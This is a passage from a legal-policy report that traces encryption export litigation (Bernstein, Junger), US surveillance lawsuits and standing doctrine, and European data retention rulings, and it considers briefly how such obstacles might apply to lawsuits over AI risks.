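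The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not go to court. If courts treat model weights as speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would have to meet the same conditions. But Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export encryption code want to use it and only a few specialists want to read it. Because the rules covered hardware as well as software, Nelson saw them as a general control on devices. Nelson would have let Bernstein claim that the rules were invalid as applied to academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. This is a good argument against such a broad ruling, though it leaves Bernstein a strong claim. Judge Myron Bright, who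 cast the second vote for Bernstein, acknowledged the force of Nelson's argument and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, when it agreed on September 30, 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel. Before the rehearing took place, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued on January 14, let anyone publish freely available source code online without review. The publisher only had to send the government the web address or a copy. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped that requirement for most code that uses standard encryption methods.

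The appeals court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000, and Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer told the court that researchers need not send an email every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances to dismiss the suit in 2003, adding that Bernstein could return to court if there was a concrete threat of enforcement. In *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Froomkin (2003) describes the government's approach as "strategic amelioration of rules whenever they looked about to be struck down". The record supports this reading, since the concession on the paper, the 2000 rule and the 2002 assurances all came while a court was considering the rules.

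Bernstein therefore won four rulings but no appellate precedent, because a withdrawn opinion is not binding. A history of EFF in the Stanford Social Innovation Review overstates this result. It credits EFF's lawyers with persuading the Supreme Court in 1995 that code is speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

### Karn and Junger

Two other plaintiffs challenged the same controls, with different results. The State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing printed source code, but required a licence for a diskette containing the same code. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government, holding that the rules were aimed at what the diskette could do, regardless of the ideas it conveyed. Patel ruled the other way a month later.

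Karn appealed, but the transfer to the Commerce Department replaced the rules before the appeals court could decide. The court sent the case back, saying "we do not reach the constitutional issues", as quoted in a later ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. When Karn applied again, the Commerce Department replied that the diskette still needed a licence. Like Bernstein's victory, the government's therefore set no appellate precedent.

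Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. He lost his lawsuit in 1998, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that the code's practical function matters only when a court weighs the reasons for regulating it.

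The Junger ruling gives governments more room than Fletcher's opinion in Bernstein did. The judges called for intermediate scrutiny, accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and said the government must show that the harms were real. Because the January 2000 rule had changed the regulations, they returned the case to the lower court without applying that test. Froomkin had doubted the wisdom of Junger's suit, but he acknowledged in 2003 that it had become the leading case after the Bernstein opinion was withdrawn.

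### The political explanation

The government's encryption policy was in trouble before Bernstein won any court rulings. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone device that provided strong encryption but left copies of the keys with two government agencies so that investigators could listen in. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* treats the proposal as the start of a decade of open conflict. Few people bought Clipper phones, and in 1994 AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the feature that gave investigators access.

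The administration then tried to use export licences to bargain for "key recovery", a similar way for investigators to obtain keys. From the end of 1996 it let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to develop key recovery. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped that condition and allowed exports of encryption of any strength to some industries abroad.

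*A Milestone in Encryption Control* considers four possible causes of the key escrow policy's failure: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, the lawsuits, disagreement in Congress, and companies' fear of losing sales abroad. It notes that earlier research had done little to weigh these causes against each other. It cites Pednekar-Magal and Shields, who suggested in 2003 that conflict between the White House and Congress may have played an important part, because Congress would have ended the Clipper chip if the White House had not. But key escrow and the export rules were separate policies, and companies' fear of losing customers does not explain why the government allowed the export of code that academics gave away.

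Expert opinion was also shifting toward looser controls. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had commissioned, concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harms and recommended relaxing export controls step by step. It appeared a month after Patel's first ruling, too soon for that ruling to have prompted it.

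Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case. The Cato Institute noted in 1999 that foreign firms already sold encryption and that software crossed borders over the internet. France and Germany both moved towards freer encryption policies that year without a First Amendment case prompting them. In July 2000 the United States loosened its rules again to match new European Union rules.

The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill would have removed most of the export controls, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House had sponsored it. A floor vote was approaching when the White House announced its new policy on September 16. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe the resulting rules as the product of a long tug of war between the computer industry and the government. Both worked for Sun Microsystems,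 which benefited from the rules, but their account fits the record of the lobbying.

The bill alone cannot explain the change. McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, noted at the time that senators could have blocked the bill and that Clinton had threatened a veto. Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, which needed support in Silicon Valley, was another possible motive. Congress never passed the bill, so the political explanation, like the legal one, relies on a threat that nobody carried out.

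In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, denied that pressure from companies was behind the change. He said the Defense Department had written the first draft and wanted simpler rules that kept a technical review before export and reporting afterwards. Attorney General Janet Reno described a year of talks with industry. Nobody mentioned the court ruling in May, but that is weak evidence that it had no influence. Officials were asking the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, so they had good reason not to credit it with changing their policy.

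### What the order of events shows

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1996 | Patel holds that source code is speech |
| May 1996 | The National Research Council recommends relaxing export controls |
| November 1996 | Clinton moves civilian encryption to the Commerce Department |
| December 1996 | Patel strikes down the State Department's rules |
| August 1997 | Patel strikes down the Commerce Department's rules |
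| September 1998 | The White House eases some exports and drops the key recovery condition |
| May 6, 1999 | The Ninth Circuit panel rules for Bernstein |
| September 16, 1999 | The White House announces much freer exports of finished products |
| September 30, 1999 | The Ninth Circuit withdraws the opinion and agrees to a rehearing |
| October 18, 1999 | The government tells the court that it is reviewing its rules on source code |
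| November 1999 | The Commerce Department circulates a draft that eases those rules |
| January 14, 2000 | The final rule frees publicly available source code |
| April 2000 | Junger wins on appeal, and Bernstein's case returns to Patel |

The September announcement did not give Bernstein what the lawsuit asked for. Broiles (1999), in *No liberalization for source code, API's*, quotes the Commerce Department as saying that source code would "continue to be reviewed under a case-by-case basis". Companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers, but a professor still could not post a program online. Complying with the May ruling was therefore unlikely to be the main aim of the September policy.

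The government's position changed within five weeks. The Commerce Department's *Appellant's Motion to Reschedule Oral Argument* (1999) told the Ninth Circuit that the earlier explanation was out of date and that officials were now reviewing the treatment of source code. The new rules were due by December 15, a day before the scheduled argument. The government asked for a delay, and the court moved the hearing to March. In November Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, wrote that the draft rules on public source code "go much further than the September announcement". His judgment is useful because he was no ally of the plaintiffs and mocked their warnings about the rules in the same message.

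Gilmore (1999), an EFF founder who worked on Bernstein's case, believed that the administration was easing the rules to avoid a binding decision by the courts or Congress. The timing fits his account, but the commercial importance of open source software may also explain the change. The Commerce Department (1999) asked companies for information about open source code when it circulated the draft rule, and the final rule cites open source development as one reason for the exemption. Linux and other free software had become commercially important by then, and companies such as Sun had their own products to protect. Most of the 19 comments on the final rule that the Bureau of Export Administration released came from companies and trade groups, including IBM, Microsoft and Sun.

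Given the dates, the lawsuit could also have influenced the September policy indirectly. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, a legal analysis from May 1999, warned that the panel's ruling had made the whole export system uncertain. Anyone can turn source code into a working program with a few commands, so controlling only finished products would have made little sense if the ruling had stood. Officials may have given up controls they expected to become unworkable.

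Political and commercial pressure probably ended the controls on commercial products, which mattered most to the economy. Rosenberg's thesis that courts need political support explains that part well. There is stronger evidence that the lawsuit changed the rules on published source code, because the government reversed its stated position during the litigation, though it might have done so without the lawsuit.

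### Code as speech after 2000

Later courts accepted that code can be speech, but that argument rarely won cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order against posting it, because copyright law targeted what the program did. EFF, which had supported the publisher, later represented the security researcher Matthew Green in challenging the same law. In December 2022 the appeals court in Washington held that the challenge was likely to fail, for much the same reason.

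Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, made the argument closest to Bernstein's original one. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files offline under the same arms export rules. The company sued in 2015 with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to block the rules, finding that the risk to national security outweighed the harm to the company. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

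The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but a group of states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked it. In 2020 the government moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department, as it had with encryption, but kept a licence requirement for posting files that are ready to load into a machine. The change of administration and the states' lawsuit thus mattered more to the outcome than the precedent on code. The contrast with encryption also suggests that Bernstein benefited from a widespread belief that encryption was useful to ordinary people.

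### Governments that want access

After 2000 the conflict shifted from exports to requests for access. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple argued, among other things, that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech, and cited Bernstein's case. EFF filed an amicus brief in support. The government withdrew in March, after an outside contractor opened the phone, so no court ruled on that argument.

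The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that one FBI unit chief had been frustrated when the contractor's success ended the case. Governments too can want a precedent more than the contents of a particular phone. The withdrawal left neither Apple nor the FBI with the legal ruling it wanted on such orders.

European judges have gone further. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another user, lost in the Russian courts and took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, where Privacy International, a British digital rights group, submitted arguments. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024) the court held that the requirement violated the right to privacy because it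 would affect all users, not just the suspects. Russia had already left the Council of Europe and refuses to carry out such judgments, so the ruling is useful mainly in other European countries, whose courts have to take its reasoning seriously.

The United Kingdom is the most important test. In January 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, according to press reports. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users in February and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Privacy International and Liberty, a civil liberties group, filed their own claim in March. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep the basic details of Apple's case secret.

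The first order ended before the tribunal ruled on it. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand after talks with the Trump administration. Press reports in October described a new order, limited to British users' data. By the end of 2025 the tribunal had not decided whether an order of this kind is lawful. The groups' litigation helped make the dispute public, but diplomatic pressure produced the only British retreat up to that point.

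### Evidence that would settle the cause

The most useful documents would date from September 16 to October 18, 1999, when officials reopened the question of source code. Justice Department lawyers must have discussed the approaching argument with the Commerce Department. A memo advising Commerce to free public source code because the government expected to lose would strongly support Gilmore and Froomkin's view. A letter from a software company that led officials to reopen the question before the Ninth Circuit granted the rehearing would instead suggest that open source businesses prompted the change. Records from the White House group that John Podesta and James Steinberg chaired could show whether anyone discussed the May ruling when drafting the September policy.

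Some of these records should now be easier to obtain. Since 2016, federal agencies have been unable to withhold a document as internal deliberation if it was at least 25 years old when requested. That now includes all documents written in 1999. But agencies can still claim that legal advice is privileged, and the legal advice matters most here.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 33 countries, already exempted software in the public domain, but the United States did not apply that exemption to encryption. For years before autumn 1999, therefore, allies' policies had been a reason to exempt published code. If the records contain no evidence of new pressure from allies or open source companies in those five weeks, the rehearing becomes the most likely reason for the change.

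## Surveillance in the United States: will a court decide at all?

Bernstein could prove his injury from the start, because the State Department had told him he needed a licence. People who suspect that an intelligence agency is copying their email get no such notice. Since 2006, civil liberties groups have sued repeatedly over the surveillance programs that the US government began after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Most of these suits ended without a final ruling on whether the programs were legal.

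The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 lets the government wiretap for intelligence purposes if it persuades a secret court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. After September 11 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, bypassed that court with President George W. Bush's approval. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which has the court approve general procedures for up to a year at a time and lets officials choose the targets, who must be foreigners abroad. When an American writes to a target, the government can collect that message too. Critics say this collection violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant.

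| Case | Years | Claim | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hepting v. AT&T* | 2006–2012 | AT&T illegally gave the NSA its customers' communications | Congress gave the phone companies immunity |
| *Clapper v. Amnesty International* | 2008–2013 | Section 702 is unconstitutional | The plaintiffs lacked standing |
| *Jewel v. NSA* | 2008–2022 | The NSA illegally collected AT&T customers' communications and records | The plaintiffs could not prove standing without state secrets |
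| *ACLU v. Clapper* | 2013–2015 | The NSA illegally collected Americans' phone records in bulk | The ACLU won, because the statute did not authorise the program |
| *Wikimedia v. NSA* | 2015–2023 | Tapping internet cables violates the First and Fourth Amendments | The government invoked the state secrets privilege |

### Congress ends the AT&T case

EFF sued AT&T in January 2006, weeks after *The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping. EFF's main witness was Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, whose documents showed the company sending copies of internet traffic to a room in San Francisco that the NSA controlled. The government intervened and asked the judge to dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

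The modern state secrets privilege dates from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment, and their widows wanted the Air Force's accident records. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold them. In *Reynolds* the privilege only removed evidence from a case that could otherwise continue, but the government now uses it to end whole lawsuits.

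Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the AT&T case in July 2006, and customers filed dozens of similar suits against phone companies. In July 2008, while the appeal was pending, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which also created Section 702. The act required judges to dismiss these suits if the attorney general certified that a company's help had been lawful or authorised, or had never happened. The attorney general made that certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the cases in 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

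EFF says Congress passed the immunity because of EFF's victories in court. If so, the case clearly illustrates Rosenberg's argument that courts need political support, since a win without it lasted only two years. The ACLU complained in *Hepting Appeals Court Judges Punt to Lower Court* (2008) that Congress had also "legalized the whole shebang."

### Injuries that nobody can prove

On the day the 2008 law took effect, the ACLU challenged Section 702 for a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations. Many of them spoke regularly to people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. They said the government would probably overhear them, and they were already paying for precautions such as travelling to meet sources in person.

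The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on five uncertain steps:

1. The government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702, although it had other surveillance powers.
3. The secret court would approve the procedures.
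4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages.
5. Those messages would include some to or from the plaintiffs.

Alito held that the cost of the plaintiffs' precautions did not give them standing because they had inflicted it on themselves. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone could get standing by buying a plane ticket. At the hearing, someone had suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was monitoring the plaintiffs. Alito replied that a terrorist could then find out whether he was a target by suing and seeing whether the judge dismissed the case.

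That is a real difficulty, but the third step looks weak. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the secret court had approved all of the more than 1,600 surveillance applications the government pursued in 2011. He thought it highly likely that the government would intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' conversations. In a footnote, Alito acknowledged that the Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough, but he thought the plaintiffs failed that test too.

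### Injuries that nobody may prove

After Congress protected AT&T, EFF sued the NSA directly on behalf of Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers. Over nearly fourteen years, the courts kept changing their reasons. The trial court first dismissed the complaint as a general grievance shared by everyone, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2011. In 2013 the trial court rejected the state secrets argument because FISA has its own procedure for a judge to examine surveillance evidence in private. In 2015 it held that the customers had not proved how the cable tapping worked, and that the state secrets privilege prevented them from finding out. By EFF's account, the court never explained the change. The trial court dismissed the remaining claims in 2019, and on June 13, 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

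The justices had rejected EFF's best argument that March in *FBI v. Fazaga*, a suit by Muslims in southern California over an informant in their community. They ruled that FISA's procedure does not override the state secrets privilege. The same month, they let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although European judges had already found that it had. Public information about a program may therefore be of little use to a plaintiff until an official confirms it.

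The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, avoided much of the guesswork that had defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. Its lawyers, who included the ACLU, argued that Wikimedia has so many readers around the world that its traffic crosses every cable carrying internet data into and out of the United States, and that the NSA monitors at least one of those cables through a program called Upstream. If the NSA copies everything on a cable to search for its targets' messages, it must copy some of Wikimedia's. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit let Wikimedia proceed but dismissed eight other plaintiffs, who had argued more loosely that the NSA must be copying nearly everything.

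Wikimedia then asked the NSA for evidence, and the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, invoked the state secrets privilege. The government's expert witness had no access to classified information, but said the NSA could in theory filter out Wikimedia's traffic before copying anything. The Fourth Circuit decided the appeal in *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021). Judge Albert Diaz and one of the other two judges found enough evidence of injury for a trial, but Diaz and the third judge held that the privilege ended the case anyway.

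Judge Diana Gribbon Motz, who dissented on the privilege, called this "a sweeping proposition", according to the Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. court upholds dismissal of lawsuit against NSA on 'state secrets' grounds*. She objected that the government could now end a suit by offering a far-fetched theory and declaring secret the facts that would test it. Her objection is persuasive, since the expert described what the NSA could do and nobody testified that the NSA did it. But a trial would have required a way to establish the truth without revealing which cables the NSA taps. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

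### A leaked order gets the ACLU into court

In June 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, including a secret court order requiring Verizon Business Network Services to hand over records of all its customers' calls. The ACLU was a customer and sued within days. The government soon confirmed that the program existed, so the ACLU knew the NSA had its records.

The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the ACLU in May 2015, less than two years after the suit began. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The judges held that "relevant" records could not mean every American's phone records, so they did not need to decide whether the program was constitutional. They declined to block the program because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating what to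 do.

On June 2, 2015, less than four weeks after the ruling, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The ruling was probably less decisive than the timing suggests, since an earlier version of the bill had passed the House in 2014 and President Obama supported the change. But Senate leaders had wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged, which became pointless once an important court had ruled that the old wording did not authorise the program.

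Other plaintiffs fared worse without the same proof. EPIC (2013) asked the Supreme Court to review the Verizon order directly, and it refused. Larry Klayman, a conservative activist, won an injunction from a trial judge in Washington, but an appeals court overturned it in August 2015 because Klayman used Verizon Wireless and the leaked order named a different Verizon company.

### Criminal defendants do not have to guess

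A defendant whose location data helped the police make an arrest has an obvious injury. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI obtained 127 days of phone location records while investigating a series of robberies. ACLU lawyers represented Timothy Carpenter in the Supreme Court, and EFF filed an amicus brief. The government had argued that people give up their privacy when they let a company hold their data, but the justices held five to four that collecting such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment.

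Police had meanwhile begun to use "geofence" warrants, which require a company to identify every phone near a crime scene. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. One such warrant led the police to Okello Chatrie, who was charged with robbing a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Google's records showed that his phone came within 150 metres of the building about ten minutes before the robbery.

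On June 29, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had carried out a search. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Justice Elena Kagan answered that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much the police take. She added that Google had pressed users to turn the service on, in some cases warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She compared location data with emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. By the same reasoning, conversations with an AI chatbot would probably be protected too.

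EFF and the ACLU filed friend-of-the-court briefs (EFF, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*, 2026), and a lawyer from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers helped represent Chatrie. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google had already moved its users' location data onto their phones in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants, so the ruling matters more for companies that still keep location data on their servers.

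A defendant may win the legal point and still be convicted. Carpenter's conviction stood because the agents had relied in good faith on the law at the time, and the trial judge in Chatrie's case had refused to exclude the evidence for a similar reason. Advocacy groups that want a precedent can accept that result more easily than the person in prison can. Criminal cases also cover only the surveillance that prosecutors use, and intelligence agencies collect most of their information without intending to use it in court.

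### Section 702 expires

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, so its defenders have to win a vote every few years. They won in 2024, after a House amendment that would have required a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications failed in a 212–212 tie. The law was next due to expire on April 20, 2026, and House Republican leaders planned an 18-month extension (Holland & Knight, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties held out for a warrant rule, according to *Keep Pushing* by EFF's Guariglia (2026), and Congress passed only short extensions.

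The last of these ran out on June 12. Democrats were refusing to renew the law because Trump had made Bill Pulte, whom they considered a loyalist, acting director of national intelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* reports that hard-line Republicans also opposed renewal. No lawsuit caused the lapse. Groups such as EFF and EPIC had spent years building support for a warrant requirement, but the dispute over Pulte's appointment may have contributed just as much to the lapse.

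The lapse did not stop the surveillance, because the secret court had approved new procedures in March 2026 and the law lets them run for their full year. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That is much of what the plaintiffs in *Clapper* wanted. But two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, which could move some of the surveillance outside the court's oversight.

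As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than 25 groups, including EFF, had written to oppose using the bill for this. The same article reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though no law required a warrant. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law in 2024, but most of the fall came earlier, so pressure from Congress and the secret court probably explains more of it than the statute does.

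### Did the losing suits achieve anything?

Lawyers who brought these cases can object that counting rulings misses much of what they won. EFF admits that it did not win *Jewel* but says its work, together with public concern, led to "some dramatic changes in NSA spying". None of the changes it cites followed from a ruling in its own cases. Congress ended the bulk phone program after Snowden's leaks and the ACLU's victory. The NSA ended its bulk collection of internet metadata in 2011, which EFF itself attributes to doubts in Congress about the program's usefulness.

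There is better evidence that the suits forced disclosures. Coats had to explain in court papers how Upstream filters and scans traffic, and confirmed that the NSA monitors at least one circuit carrying international internet communications. An NSA witness also confirmed the accuracy of a 2011 opinion by the secret court, which later persuaded two judges that Wikimedia had evidence of injury. The government released that opinion in August 2013, after EFF had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but only once Snowden's leaks had begun. In 2014, a judge in *Jewel* stopped the NSA from destroying records. Two years later the judge let EFF question the agency, which no court had allowed before in a case about warrantless surveillance, but EFF learned almost nothing new from the answers.

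The most useful disclosure came from *Clapper*, which the plaintiffs lost. The government had assured the justices that prosecutors would tell defendants when evidence came from Section 702, and Alito cited this to show that someone could still challenge the law. Prosecutors had not been doing so. After press reports exposed this in 2013, the Justice Department began sending notices, including one to Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who had already pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching Section 702 data for his communications, but refused to exclude the evidence. The failed civil suit thus helped a criminal defendant get a ruling, nearly twelve years later, that its own plaintiffs could not.

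### Would AI cases meet the same obstacles?

Someone suing over a feared AI catastrophe would have trouble meeting Alito's test. A developer would have to train a dangerous model, its safeguards would have to fail, either a criminal would have to misuse it or the model would have to escape control, and the plaintiff would have to be injured as a result. Alito was especially unwilling to guess what independent people would do, which is a serious problem for any claim about misuse. The ACLU could use a leaked document to show that the NSA already had its phone records, but a plaintiff cannot prove in the same way that a model will injure them next year.

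The "substantial risk" footnote gives plaintiffs more room to establish standing. California's required disclosures may include a company's own estimate of a danger, which would be better evidence than anything the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had. The Ninth Circuit's 2011 ruling in *Jewel* also helps, because it lets an injury count even if millions of people share it. State courts often have looser standing rules, which is one reason to sue AI companies there.

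Secrecy should be less of an obstacle in lawsuits against private developers. Companies can claim that their training methods are trade secrets, but judges usually deal with this by limiting who may see the evidence, and the case continues. The state secrets privilege would again be an obstacle if the challenge concerned an intelligence agency's use of AI or a company's classified work for one. Insiders may still be essential. Klein gave EFF its evidence against AT&T, and the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 could encourage employees of AI companies to come forward too.

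A regulated company has none of these problems. In 2008 Yahoo refused to obey an order under the law that preceded Section 702. The secret court ruled against it. An appeals court considered Yahoo's argument that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, but upheld the decision that August. Yahoo got an answer on the constitutional question within a year, while AT&T's customers spent nearly fourteen years trying to get one. An AI developer facing a fine under a safety law is in the same position as Yahoo.

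Expiry dates would also work differently for AI laws. Section 702 gives the government a power, so its critics gain if Congress fails to renew it. An AI safety law would limit companies, so they would gain if a deadlock let it expire. The AT&T case is also a warning for advocates, because a legislature can end private lawsuits it dislikes by granting immunity, even for past conduct.

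## Data protection and retention in Europe: do court victories last?

Digital Rights Ireland's challenge to the EU's data retention directive took eight years, but unlike *Jewel* it ended in a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful. European groups have since won several more rulings on surveillance and data transfers. Governments have responded to most of these rulings with new laws, some very similar to the old ones.

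| Case | Decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* | April 2014 | The EU's data retention directive is invalid |
| *Schrems I* | October 2015 | The Safe Harbour agreement on transfers to the United States falls |
| *Tele2/Watson* | December 2016 | States may not have everyone's data stored to fight crime |
| *Schrems II* | July 2020 | The Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbour, falls |
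| *La Quadrature du Net* | October 2020 | General storage is lawful during a serious threat to national security |
| *Big Brother Watch* | May 2021 | Bulk interception is lawful with safeguards that Britain lacked |
| *La Quadrature du Net II* | April 2024 | States may have everyone's IP addresses stored to fight any crime, on strict conditions |
| *Latombe* | September 2025 | The third transfer agreement stands; an appeal is pending |

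### Why European judges reach the merits

A plaintiff in Europe rarely has to prove that someone read their messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice held that a duty to store people's data interferes with their privacy whether or not it inconveniences them, so every phone customer had grounds for a complaint. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, lets people challenge a secret surveillance law if it could affect them and they have no effective remedy at home. Under either rule, the plaintiffs in *Clapper* would probably have got a decision on whether Section 702 was lawful.

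European challengers also have a clearer right to rely on than American plaintiffs, who have to use the Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791 and does not mention data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8, and requires an independent authority to supervise the use of that data. A government has to show that any interference with these rights is strictly necessary.

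Advocacy groups reach the Court of Justice mainly through references from national judges, as Golunova and Tas explain in *Guardians of Digital Rights*. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net sued the Commission directly over the Privacy Shield, but the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, had not ruled when the Court of Justice struck down the agreement on a reference from Ireland. A reference also lets the Court of Justice rule on the law using facts found by the national court. In *Schrems I*, the Irish High Court found that Snowden's revelations demonstrated "significant over-reach" by the NSA, and the Court of Justice could work from that finding without confirmation from any American official.

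### Data retention since 2014

Retention laws cover traffic and location data (who contacted whom, when and from where) but not what people said. In 2014 the Court of Justice objected that the directive covered the whole population, including people with no link to crime, and set no objective limits on access. The ruling invalidated the directive but not the national laws that implemented it. Austria's Constitutional Court struck down the Austrian law within three months. The British Parliament passed a replacement in about a week. In Sweden, the phone company Tele2 stopped storing the data, and the regulator ordered it to start again.

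The EU's Court of Justice heard Tele2's case together with a challenge to the British law that Liberty's lawyers had brought for two members of Parliament, David Davis and Tom Watson. The court held that states may not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data in order to fight crime. They may order companies to store data about particular people or places, but only to fight serious crime. Governments were slow to comply. Privacy International reviewed the laws of 21 member states in 2017 and found that most still did not comply with the ruling. Britain tightened its rules in 2018, after Liberty won again in the High Court. Ireland did not change its law until 2022, after Graham Dwyer, a convicted murderer, won on the same point at the Court of Justice.

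Several governments replied that targeted storage is useless, because the police do not know in advance whose records they will need. This is a serious objection, and French and Belgian judges put it to the Court of Justice. In October 2020 the court kept its general ban but set out exceptions:

- During a genuine and serious threat to national security, a state may have companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited period.
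- To fight serious crime, it may have them keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for a limited period.
- To fight crime of any kind, it may have them keep subscribers' identity details.

In April 2021, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, used the national security exception to preserve most of France's data retention system. It accepted that terrorism was a continuing threat and told the government to review that threat regularly. It also let the police obtain the stored data in serious criminal cases, a workaround that the Court of Justice rejected a year later in Dwyer's case.

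La Quadrature du Net's next case, against the French agency that pursues online piracy, ended in a further concession to governments. In April 2024 the judges held that storing everyone's IP addresses does not necessarily interfere seriously with privacy if companies keep them strictly apart from other records, so that nobody can build a profile of a user.

Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled one retention law in 2015 and several provisions of its replacement in 2021. Parliament passed another law in 2022, and opponents brought five actions against it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises the September 3, 2026 opinion of Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges. Szpunar would extend the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data, allowing states to require general storage if companies keep the categories of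 data genuinely separate. He still finds the Belgian law unlawful because it does not require this separation and lets companies decide some of what they store and for how long. The opinion does not bind the judges, who were then beginning to deliberate. If they follow it, the challengers will win this case but lose much of the rule established in 2016.

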